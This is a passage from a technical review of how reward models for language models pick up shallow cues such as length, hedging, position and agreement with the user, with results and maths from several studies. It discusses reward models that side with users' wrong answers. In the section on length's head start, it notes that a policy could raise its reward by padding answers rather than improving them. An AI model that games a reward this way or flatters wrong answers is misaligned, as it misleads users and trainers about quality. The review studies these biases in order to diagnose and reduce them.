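A pretrained network can probably read length very easily. Reward models usually compute their score from the internal state at the last token, and transformers keep track of each token's position. The two answers being compared follow the same prompt, so the difference in position between their last tokens is the difference in their lengths. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) cites earlier work in which probes recovered length and word order from sentence representations. This supports the guess, but that work used older networks and single sentences.

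A probe can also miss amplification. In the artificial datasets above, a linear classifier could read either cue whatever its scale, but the nonlinear networks favoured the amplified one. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define availability in a way that takes scale into account. They use the neural tangent kernel $K$, whose entry for two examples records how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. If $g$ is the list of labels, +1 or −1, that a cue assigns to the examples, its availability is

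$$A = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of the kernel. The value is high when a step on one example also helps the network with other examples that the cue puts in the same class.

For a reward model whose head starts with all weights at zero, the formula becomes simple. The kernel entry for pairs $i$ and $j$ is then $\Delta h_i \cdot \Delta h_j$, where $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two answers' internal states, and

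$$A = \frac{n\,\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\,\Delta h_i.$$

The vector $m$ is the average change in the network's internal state when the cue is added. A cue is available in this sense if adding it moves the pretrained network's state far and in a consistent direction. Anyone with the base model and a few hundred pairs can calculate this before reward training.

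Lim and colleagues also show that linear networks follow shortcuts when most training examples contain them. This does not contradict Hermann and colleagues, because the solution Lim and colleagues analyse is the linear rule with the smallest squared error on the training data. A network that finds this rule uses the shortcut only as much as the data justify for a linear rule, so this is not excess reliance.

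### Removing cues from finished reward models

Most measurements of reward models are made after training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models. Three come from the developer Skywork and share a training procedure but start from different base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. AllenAI trained the fourth, also from Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is OpenAssistant's 2023 reward model, based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model.

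For each cue, they collected examples with and without it, averaged the final internal states of each group, and took the direction from one average to the other. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each internal state $h$ with

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is a null-space projection, which removes everything in the state that lies along $p$ and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged.

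The length test used school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a right answer, averaging 171 words, and a wrong one, averaging 184, and then padded the right answer to an average of 477 words. The agreement test added a wrong suggestion from the user to multiple-choice questions that the reward model answered correctly.

| Reward model | Right answer beats wrong one | Same, right answer padded | Same, padded, length direction removed | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
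|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it picked the right answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was padded to make it longer. The same padding lowered the accuracy of the four newer models by 7.5 to 25 points, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to prevent length bias. Removing the length direction eliminated the DeBERTa model's preference for longer answers and most of the penalty on them in three of the newer models, but made little difference to Skywork-Llama-8B.

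The penalty for padding is a fault when it makes a wrong answer win, as it sometimes does. Penalising padding isn't obviously wrong in itself, since the human raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study disliked padding too. The penalty also seems limited to heavy padding. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary answers to each maths problem, the correlations between the newer models' scores and answer length were between −0.02 and +0.03.

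Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" on four sets of questions. The hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of the multiple-choice maths questions. This is stronger evidence of a fault than the confidence scores in Leng and colleagues' study, where the compared answers were often identical. After Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction, no model lost more than two points. The models also became more discriminating. They generally still preferred the direct version when they ranked the answers correctly, and more often preferred the hedged version when they ranked them incorrectly.

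Explicit ratings of low, medium or high confidence were harder to correct. Fully removing the direction raised the correlation between the model's preferred rating and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the direction apparently carried useful information about whether an answer was right.

Each model's accuracy also depended on where the right option appeared in a list, and the effect of removing this position bias also varied by model. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 after removal, while for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it only fell from 17.2 to 16.0. Removing length, position and hedging biases together reduced general accuracy only slightly, with the average score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, falling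 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

This treatment did not work well for agreement with the user. On multiple-choice maths questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B got right without a suggestion, it favoured a user's wrong suggestion 75.6% of the time, and removing the agreement direction raised this to 88.7%. When the user was right and the model was wrong by itself, the removal lowered the share of right answers from 96.3% to 27.6%. In other cases the removal reduced harmful agreement, but it usually reduced helpful agreement too.

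The fifth cue was the style of particular language models. For each of ten models, Fein and colleagues compared the probability it assigned to an answer with the median of the other nine, then correlated this measure with the reward over 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and the largest, 0.37, was between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They think this bias is too entangled with content to be removed using a single direction. Part of the correlation may not be bias, because answers to which one model assigns an unusually high probability may also be better.

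### What removal after training cannot establish

It is tempting to conclude that length and hedging were easy for the base models to read, and that agreement and style were hard. The removal experiment doesn't support either half of that conclusion. Suppose the reward head is linear, so that $r = w \cdot h + b$, and let $d$ be the difference between the average internal states with and without a cue. The average difference in reward is $w \cdot d$. Since $p$ points along $d$, full projection changes $d$ to

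$$d - (p^\top d)\,p = 0.$$

The average difference in reward therefore vanishes on the examples used to find $p$, whatever the cue. The experiment can still show whether the correction carries over to new examples and whether the reward model keeps its other abilities. Removing length and hedging largely passes both tests, but removing agreement fails the second because it also discards helpful agreement. The experiment shows how well each cue can be separated from useful information, which need not be related to how easily the base model could read the cue.

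Training can also create the direction. If a reward model learns to score long answers higher, $w \cdot d$ must be positive, so its final internal state must differ with length along $w$, even if the base model's state did not.

How easily a cue can be read from a model after training also doesn't indicate how much the model relies on it. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate padded from concise answers and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random padded answer above a random concise one. The AUC was at least 0.996 in each of the four newer models and 0.837 in the DeBERTa model, but padding changed the DeBERTa model's accuracy by 34 points, more than any other model's. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* similarly reports that training a model not to use a bias can make that bias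 easier to read from its representations.

The DeBERTa result is less of a problem if relative availability is what matters. DeBERTa scored no better than chance on the maths answers before padding, so length was easier for it to read than correctness, even though the newer models represented length more clearly. But this inference rests on the finished model, and the result may only mean that a model that can't judge the maths uses length instead.

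Sycophancy's low readability, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.77, is misleading for another reason. The classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one, which requires knowing the answer to the question. Fein and colleagues suggest that both kinds of agreement share a direction, in which case agreement itself could be very easy to read. Style, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85, is a better candidate for a cue that is hard to read linearly, and all five reward models still responded to it, though weakly. A cue can therefore influence a reward model without being cleanly readable along one direction, so availability can't simply mean linear readability.

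### What reward models inherit from their base models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that pretraining matters. They had ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, score a large set of one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. When one developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, the top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

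The difference was already present before preference training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 such nouns and found the same contrast in both the chat versions and the versions that had only been pretrained. They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and the contrast appeared again. It was "surprisingly durable" as they varied the source and amount of preference data.

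These experiments show that two reward models can learn different preferences from the same labels, which predictivity alone can't explain. They don't show that one base model could read achievement words more easily than the other. A reward model might inherit a preference because its base model already assigned higher probability to certain answers, even if both base models represented every answer equally well. The labels also have little chance to override an inherited preference here, because one-word answers about the greatest thing ever are rare in preference data, whereas length varies in almost every training pair.

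Christian and colleagues listed the first tokens on which the Llama and Gemma chat models differed most. Of these, Gemma most strongly favoured the markdown code for bold text, ahead of "Love". A reward model could inherit its base model's formatting preferences in the same way as its word preferences, but the study didn't test this.

Fein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models inherit their preferences from their base models only to a limited extent. Skywork-Qwen-8B's rewards correlated less with the style of Qwen3-8B (0.06) than with that of Llama-3.1-8B (0.17), the opposite of what we would expect if reward models simply favoured whatever their base model would write. For padding, the training procedure seems to have mattered more than the base model. The three Skywork models lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points, while AllenAI's model lost 25.0 despite starting from the same Llama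 model as one of them. For hedging, the Skywork models differed more from one another than the two Llama-based models did. Five models are too few to settle how much each factor contributes.

### A measurement that avoids the circle

Hermann and colleagues define availability as whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than "a purely statistical account would predict". Explaining excess reliance on a cue by its availability is therefore circular, because any such cue is available by definition. In their study of birds, they first inferred that the background was more available because the networks followed it more than the best classifier did. But they then enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background, and the networks relied more on the bird. These changes tested the explanation because they varied availability while the background's predictivity was known.

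Lim and colleagues only partly avoid circularity. They define availability without reference to the network's final choice, but they picked the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, then found that these labels had higher availability than the true ones. Other labels, which the network ignored, might have scored just as high. The kernel also changes as a network learns, so only a score computed at the start of training is a prediction.

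A fair test of availability in reward models would start with several base models that have had no preference training. Researchers would measure how easily length, tone, formatting and correctness can be extracted from each, and record in advance which base models they expect to produce reward models that rely too heavily on each cue. They would then train a reward model from each base model on the same labels and measure its excess reliance on each cue, meaning its reliance beyond that of the best predictor of those labels. Availability would be supported if excess reliance on length were greatest where length had been easiest to extract relative to correctness. If the excess were about the same regardless of the initial measurements, some other part of training would have to explain it.

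Base models differ in many ways, so a direct intervention would be more convincing than comparing them. Researchers could take copies of one base model, find the direction that represents length in an intermediate layer, and scale activations along it by a different factor in each copy, as Hermann and colleagues did with $\alpha$. The labels and the rest of the training would stay the same. If reliance on length rose with the factor, availability would be a cause of it. If reliance did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because later layers could have learned to undo the scaling. The researchers would then have to check whether the amplified signal had survived training.

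## Order of learning: which cue lowers the loss first

A reward model is likely to learn a cue quickly if the cue greatly changes the pretrained network's internal state, because a small change in the reward head's weights can then change the margin. The model might rely on length simply because length lowered the loss first. Training may have ended, or the gradients may have become much smaller, before the model learned to judge quality.

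### Why an early cue can weaken the signal for later ones

Since $\sigma'(m) = \sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, the Bradley-Terry loss $L = -\log \sigma(m)$ on a pair with reward margin $m$ gives, for any parameter $\theta$ of the network,

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\sigma'(m)}{\sigma(m)}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta} = \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

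The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the rejected answer being the better one, and it scales the pair's gradient. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model has the order wrong, 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4.

The size of the gradient from a pair doesn't depend on which cue produced the score margin. Suppose a labeler prefers an answer that is both correct and longer, and the reward model already scores it 4 points higher for its length alone. Training on that pair will then teach the model almost nothing about correctness.

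How much this matters over a whole dataset depends on the early cue's predictivity. Suppose the cue is right in a share $\rho$ of pairs, and the model has learned the best weight for it, so that the margin is $\log(\rho/(1-\rho))$ in one direction or the other. The pull is $1-\rho$ on the pairs where the cue is right and $\rho$ on the pairs where it is wrong, which gives an average of

$$\rho(1-\rho) + (1-\rho)\rho = 2\rho(1-\rho).$$

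If a second cue makes its errors independently of the first, its gradient shrinks in proportion to the average pull. When the first cue is always right, like colour in the coloured-shape experiment, the average pull falls towards zero, leaving little gradient for learning shape afterwards. When the first cue is right 95% of the time, the average pull falls from 0.5 to 0.095. But length is right in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, so the average pull falls only to 0.494. Even if the model gave length enough weight to produce margins of 2, the average would still be 0.46. Length therefore can't have prevented the model from learning quality on WebGPT in this way, though the model may have started learning length earlier.

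### A head start for length

A linear reward with two cues shows how large that head start can be. In each pair, let cue $k$ differ between the preferred and the rejected answer by $a_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is +1 if the cue favours the preferred answer and −1 if it favours the other. The amplitude $a_k$ is the size of the difference. The margin is

$$m = \sum_k w_k a_k s_k = \sum_k c_k s_k, \qquad c_k = a_k w_k,$$

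so $c_k$ is what cue $k$ contributes to the margin. Give length its WebGPT predictivity of 0.557 and an amplitude of 4. Give quality an assumed predictivity of 0.75 and an amplitude of 1, and let the two cues' errors be independent.

With all weights at zero, each pair has a pull of 0.5. The average of $s_k$ is $2\rho_k - 1$, so the weight $w_k$ grows at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}a_k(2\rho_k-1)$, and the contribution grows at

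$$\frac{dc_k}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_k^2\,(2\rho_k - 1).$$

Amplitude enters the rate twice because a larger cue receives a larger gradient and each unit of its weight also changes the margin more. Without the shared factor of one half, the rate is 16 × 0.114 = 1.82 for length and 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 for quality. Length's contribution to the margin therefore initially grows 3.6 times as fast as quality's, although length is a much worse predictor.

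The table follows ordinary gradient descent on the whole dataset with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | Contribution of length | Contribution of quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 55.7% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Full convergence | 0.23 | 1.10 | 75% |

For the first nine steps, the model scores the longer answer higher whenever the cues disagree. At step 10, quality slightly outweighs length, and from then on the model scores the better answer higher in every disagreement. The change is this abrupt only because the size of each cue doesn't vary.

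The early model is wrong because quality contributes too little to its scores. Length never contributes more than the 0.23 that its predictivity justifies. Even so, a policy trained on the early scores would gain more by lengthening its answers than by improving them.

Once a linear model has fully converged, a cue's amplitude no longer matters, because a smaller weight can offset a larger amplitude. This holds only if the loss has a minimum at finite weights, as it does here because no weights fit all the labels. A large network may be able to memorise its labels, and then no such minimum exists. Experiments by Hermann and colleagues showed that nonlinear networks can also keep favouring an amplified cue.

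Length's head start also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which removes one of the two factors of amplitude. With batches of 32 pairs, length would start about 2.3 times as fast as quality, instead of 3.6 times. With one pair per batch, quality would start slightly faster than length. In a real network, each cue is spread over many weights, so the adjustment would be less exact.

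### How long reward models train

If the head start fades with training, short training should preserve it, and published reward models are trained briefly. Singhal and colleagues usually trained for one or two epochs (passes through the data) and mention earlier work in which one epoch worked best. Liu and colleagues trained their 2026 *DynaCF* reward models for one epoch. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, call one or two epochs standard for fine-tuning in general. Commercial developers may train differently.

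But a single epoch can include many updates. WebGPT has about 18,000 training pairs, so one pass in small batches makes thousands. Singhal and colleagues also kept training until held-out accuracy stopped rising. A developer who followed that rule in the worked example would continue past step nine, because accuracy is about to jump by 19 points. When Singhal and colleagues continued to five epochs, held-out accuracy didn't fall much, but they don't report that it rose.

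So stopping training too soon probably doesn't explain the bias alone. For reward models to keep favouring the cues they learned first, something must prevent them from relying more on quality as training continues. They may be unable to assess quality any better, or there may be an easier way to lower the loss, such as memorising individual pairs.

### Confident predictions follow length

Singhal and colleagues used the five-epoch runs to see which training pairs a reward model learns. They averaged each pair's margin over all epochs after the first. Most averages were close to zero, and most margins changed little during training. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average margin and calculated the accuracy of the length heuristic in each group.

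The length heuristic's accuracy rose steadily with the margin. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when a model was confidently right, and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT. On Stack and RLCD, the pairs whose margins changed most tended to end up ranked correctly, so those models apparently had other signals to learn from besides length.

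Singhal and colleagues suspected that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has too much influence on training. The gradient makes this plausible only early on, since a pair with a large correct margin barely pulls on the weights. To test the idea, they retrained each reward model on roughly the half of the data where the original had been least confident. (The inequalities printed in the paper would exclude every pair, so the description in words is presumably the right one.)

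| Dataset | Correlation with length, all pairs | Same, low-confidence pairs only | Accuracy, all pairs | Same, low-confidence pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 0.67 | 61.5% | 58.8% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 0.31 | 70% | 59.5% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.57 | 80% | 77.2% |

On WebGPT, the correlation with length hardly changed, so the easy pairs can't be its main source. On Stack, the correlation fell a lot, but accuracy also fell by more than ten points, which suggests that this model had learned less overall.

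These records are weak evidence of what the models learned first, because they leave out the first epoch. A reward model that scored answers mostly by length would produce the same pattern at any point in training. The confident errors are more informative. The loss gradient with respect to the margin is about seven times as large for a pair with a margin of −2 as for one with a margin of +2, yet such errors still stood out in the averages over four further epochs. Some may have disappeared in the later epochs, which an average would hide, but the models evidently had trouble learning anything from those pairs that would correct the errors.

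### Memorising the exceptions

In other conditions, reward models do correct such errors, by remembering them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's performance on a pair depends on having trained on that pair. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, the memorisation of a pair is

$$E[p \mid \text{pair in the training data}] - E[p \mid \text{pair held out}].$$

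If a pair averages 0.9 when the model has trained on it and 0.3 when it hasn't, its memorisation is the difference, 0.6. To estimate both averages, they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. They held out whole users at a time so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from their other choices.

The experiments used two datasets. PRISM has 57,900 pairs of answers from 21 language models, which about 1,400 people rated on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, and training adjusted only added parameters, about 2% of the total.

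Most pairs scored well whether or not the model had trained on them. To find out what distinguished the rest, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, such as length, emotion and whether it complied with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small network to predict the two averages from these features, then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to measure each feature group's contribution. The table gives the average size of some of these contributions.

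| Group of features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community, in training | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of users' preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals, disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

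Length and complexity mattered about twice as much for held-out pairs as for training pairs. A reward model tended to rank an unseen pair correctly when the preferred answer was the longer or more complex one, but more often needed to train on the pair when it was the shorter or simpler one. A separate analysis of the language model's internal states gave a consistent result on PRISM. The preferred answers tended to be brief, sometimes a single word, in the pairs that the reward models got right only after training on them. Similarly, the models favoured answers that complied and had to memorise cases where the user preferred a refusal.

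Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as overgeneralising length, but the difference between the columns doesn't establish that. A model relies less on any cue for pairs whose labels it has memorised, so even a model that gave length exactly the right weight would rely on it more for pairs it had never seen. To show that the model relies too much on length, they would have to compare its held-out predictions with those of the best predictor of the labels.

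In PRISM, the strongest cue was which model had written the answer. The reward models weren't told this, so they must have inferred it from style. Part of this reliance is justified, because some models do write better answers, and the reward models ranked the 21 models much as the users did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85). But it leads to mistakes when a weaker model gives the better answer, and the reward models largely memorised those cases. The Community dataset can't be used to test for this cue because one model wrote all the answers. The reward models did do worse there on unseen users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment.

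The models also gained most from training on pairs where users had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a waste of memory, because a good reward model would handle obvious cases by rule and memorise the difficult ones. For PRISM, the result may be partly due to a term they had added to the training loss, based on the gap between the user's two ratings. They had no such ratings for Community, so they estimated preference strength from prompts that several users had answered, but the result was similar.

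Memorisation might explain why further training doesn't teach a reward model to rely on quality as much as length. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three epochs, although held-out accuracy was best after one. Accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community, while the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass. The exceptions to the length rule produce the largest gradients, and a network that can recognise them individually can fit them without learning a better rule.

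That sequence, with the rule first and the exceptions later, is an inference, because Verhoeven and colleagues measured the features' contributions only at the end of training. They also stress that these are associations, not causes. Their estimates for held-out pairs are noisy because each is based on only five models, though a smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same results. Not all reward models memorise so readily. Singhal and colleagues' models were still close to zero on most training pairs after five epochs.

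### When to measure sensitivity to style

If a reward model's reliance on a cue changes during training, a measurement taken at the start may be out of date by the end. *DynaCF*, a method for reducing reliance on style, allows a test of this. For each training pair, Liu and colleagues used fixed rules to make up to six altered copies of the preferred answer, for example by removing markdown, cutting repetition or replacing confident phrases with neutral ones. The rejected answer stayed the same. If $m_i$ is the margin on pair $i$ and $m_{ik}$ is the margin when copy $k$ replaces the preferred answer, the pair's sensitivity is

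$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_k |m_i - m_{ik}| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[m_{ik} < 0],$$

where $K_i$ is the number of copies and $\mu$ is a penalty for copies that score below the rejected answer. The pair's loss then gets a weight of

$$w_i = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s_i).$$

If removing the bullet points from a preferred answer lowers the margin from 1.5 to 1.1, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. If the margin falls to −0.2 instead, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The copies are used only to set the weights. When Liu and colleagues also trained on them as extra preference pairs, the results got worse.

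The full method uses the ordinary loss for the first 5% of training and then recomputes the sensitivities with the current model. The effect of timing was tested on Qwen3-4B by computing the sensitivities at different times and evaluating each version on RM-Bench. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| When sensitivity is computed | Hard comparisons | All comparisons |
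|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after the first 5% | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Repeatedly, at the longest interval tested | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| Repeatedly, at the shortest interval tested | 48.4% | 72.6% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Weights computed before training made results worse, but recomputing them during training helped, and recomputing more often helped more. Liu and colleagues conclude that reliance on style emerges during training, so early scores identify the wrong pairs. The version that kept recomputing reached 72.0% overall even without an initial period of ordinary training, so poor early weights did little harm as long as later updates corrected them.

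The result before training has a simpler explanation. A new reward head has learned nothing about preferences, so its sensitivities are close to arbitrary, and reducing the weight of arbitrary pairs wastes data. The scores taken after 5% of training are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model learns style cues first. If the model already relied on style by then, those scores should have been useful, but the resulting model did slightly worse than one trained normally. The difference is about one point, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars, so it may be chance.

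Recomputing updates the list of suspect pairs, but it also tends to lower the weight of every pair as training goes on. This is because the sensitivity is measured in units of reward, so it tends to rise as margins grow. The full method may therefore work partly by slowing the later stages of training. A control that gave the same average weight to randomly chosen pairs would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

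### Speed as the way availability acts

Im and Li offer the best evidence that a measurement made before training can predict how quickly a model learns. They used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, to teach Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no to statements as a given persona would. An agreeable persona, for example, should say yes to treating people with kindness and no to enjoying confrontations. Each persona had 500 statements to say yes to and 500 to say no to.

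For each persona, they considered the distance between the average internal state for the yes statements and the average for the no statements, which they call preference distinguishability. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages, $d$ is the number of dimensions and training changes only the output layer $W$, they prove that after $t$ steps, with high probability,

$$\lVert W(t) - W(0)\rVert \le 6\beta'\eta t\,\frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_-\rVert}{\sqrt d},$$

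where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta'$ is a constant from the training objective. An upper limit can't show that anything is learned quickly, but a further theorem gives a minimum rate of improvement, also proportional to the distance, when the states vary little around their averages. In the experiments, the loss fell faster for personas with a greater distance. This was still true when they trained all the parameters and when they switched to Mistral-7B.

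Im and Li also studied models that learn several behaviours together. Let $b_i$ be the difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ for behaviour $i$. The first update is proportional to the average $\bar b$ of these vectors, and it improves behaviour $i$ in proportion to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. If two behaviours have perpendicular vectors of lengths 4 and 1, the products are 8 and 0.5, so the first behaviour improves 16 times as fast. The rate depends on the squared amplitude, as in the worked example. When they trained pairs of behaviours together, the losses separated widely where these products differed a lot and stayed close where they were similar.

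The behaviours Im and Li studied didn't compete as length and quality do, because each statement belonged to one behaviour and the model could learn both. The personas also differed in subject matter, not just in the distance between their yes and no statements. Another experiment comes closer to changing only that distance. After training on a persona, the yes and no statements were further apart, and the model then learned the reversed labels faster than an untrained copy did, though the two copies also differed in other ways. Im and Li caution that their theory may not carry over to other training methods.

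These results suggest that availability helps determine the order of learning, rather than competing with it as an explanation. In the worked example, the initial growth of a cue is proportional to $a^2(2\rho-1)$. The factor $2\rho-1$ is the cue's predictivity above chance, and $a^2$ is almost exactly the squared distance that the cue moves the network's state, which is the main term in Lim and colleagues' measure of availability. In this example, length is learned first because its availability makes it fast to learn.

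The two explanations predict different results later in training. If the model merely learns length first, the influence of length relative to correctness should peak early and then decline. If the network's nonlinear layers favour length throughout training, that relative influence should stay high. Researchers could tell which happens by saving copies of a reward model throughout the first epoch and testing each on two sets of counterfactual pairs, one that varies only padding and one that varies only factual errors. The pairs would have to be new to the model, because memorised exceptions could look like better judgement on pairs it had trained on.

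## What happens when a cue is balanced, injected or penalised

Researchers can test the rival explanations by changing how well a cue predicts the labels and training a new reward model on the result. Some have removed length's advantage from the data, and others have planted a cue, such as bold text, at a known rate. The explanations predict different outcomes:

| Explanation | If length no longer predicts the label | If a planted cue predicts it at a known rate |
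|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | Reliance on length disappears | Reliance matches the rate |
| Description length | Reliance disappears, because the rule saves no bits | Cues with short rules get more weight than the rate justifies |
| Sensitivity | Reliance disappears | Cues that survive small edits get extra weight |
| Availability | Some reliance may remain if the network represents length together with a useful cue | Cues that the network reads easily get extra weight |
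| Order of learning | Reliance disappears, and the model learns quality at least as well | Quick cues dominate early, then others catch up |

Balancing a cue is a weaker test than injecting one, because none of the explanations predicts that a network will learn a rule that no longer fits the labels. Injecting a cue can distinguish between the explanations, since the experimenter knows how much weight the cue deserves.

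### Two ways to weaken length

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by discarding pairs until the preferred answer was, for example, 20 tokens longer than the other as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. Always choosing the longer answer is then right half the time. If the longer answer was originally preferred in a share $\rho$ of pairs, balancing discards at least $2\rho - 1$ of the data, which is 11% of WebGPT, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD.

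Another method, random pairing, keeps all the original pairs and adds new ones. Each new pair combines a rejected answer with a preferred answer to a different prompt, and labels the rejected answer as better because it at least addresses the question.

| Dataset | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation with length, balanced | Accuracy, random pairs added | Correlation with length, random pairs added |
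|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 52.6% | −0.13 | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| Stack | 61.9% | −0.09 | 72.6% | 0.37 |
| RLCD | 73.1% | 0.62 | 80% | 0.43 |

Ordinary training had given correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Balancing removed the preference for length entirely on WebGPT and Stack, so these reward models would not have acquired it without the labels' slight tilt towards longer answers. Whatever the mechanism, the network exaggerates an advantage that longer answers already have in the data.

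On WebGPT, accuracy fell almost to chance when the reward model gained nothing from length. This is evidence against the idea that length crowds out quality. If it did, the model should have learned to judge quality better.

Part of the reason may be that balancing also weakens cues that accompany length. Suppose labelers ignore length and choose the more complete answer 60% of the time, and the more complete answer is longer in 80% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 56% of the time, about as often as in WebGPT. After balancing, completeness predicts only 56.5% of the remaining labels, down from 60%, so the network has a weaker signal to learn from.

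The same example explains how a balanced reward model can come to dislike length. Balancing keeps only a fraction $(1-\rho)/\rho$ of the pairs that the longer answer won, which multiplies the odds of the longer answer winning by that fraction, whatever else is true of the pair. The best weight on length therefore changes to

$$w'_{\text{length}} = w_{\text{length}} - \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

In the example, the correct weight for length was zero to begin with, so its new weight is −log(0.56/0.44) = −0.24, while completeness keeps its weight of 0.41. The small negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack may be overcorrections of this kind.

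### What carries length on RLCD

RLCD is the exception, since balancing barely changed its correlation with length. The rejected reply in each RLCD pair came from a worse prompt, for example one with an added request for unhelpful outputs. The balanced reward model still predicted 73.1% of the labels, so it had learned something other than length, likely whether the reply engages with the request. The policy's replies averaged only 59 tokens before reinforcement learning, and among replies that short, one that engages is probably longer than one that dismisses the user. A reward model that favours engagement could therefore favour long replies without measuring length.

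This can't be the whole explanation, because the best predictor's scores would have no correlation with length on the balanced pairs. Engagement and length must be more closely correlated in the policy's own replies, where Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation, than in the training pairs. That is plausible, since a model told to be unhelpful may ramble, whereas the policy's poor replies may just be short. Another explanation, availability, is that the network represents engagement and length in similar ways, so learning one also teaches it some of the other. Padding a dismissive reply without making it more helpful would help decide between the two explanations, because a higher score would mean the reward model was responding to length itself.

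### Why random pairs worked better

Random pairing reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. The formula for the best predictor of limited accuracy, applied to the new accuracies, gives correlations of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.49. The augmented reward models' correlations are below all three, so by this rough standard they no longer rely too much on length. They used the same base model and original labels as before. Length was still as simple to state and as easy to read, so neither property makes excessive reliance on it unavoidable.

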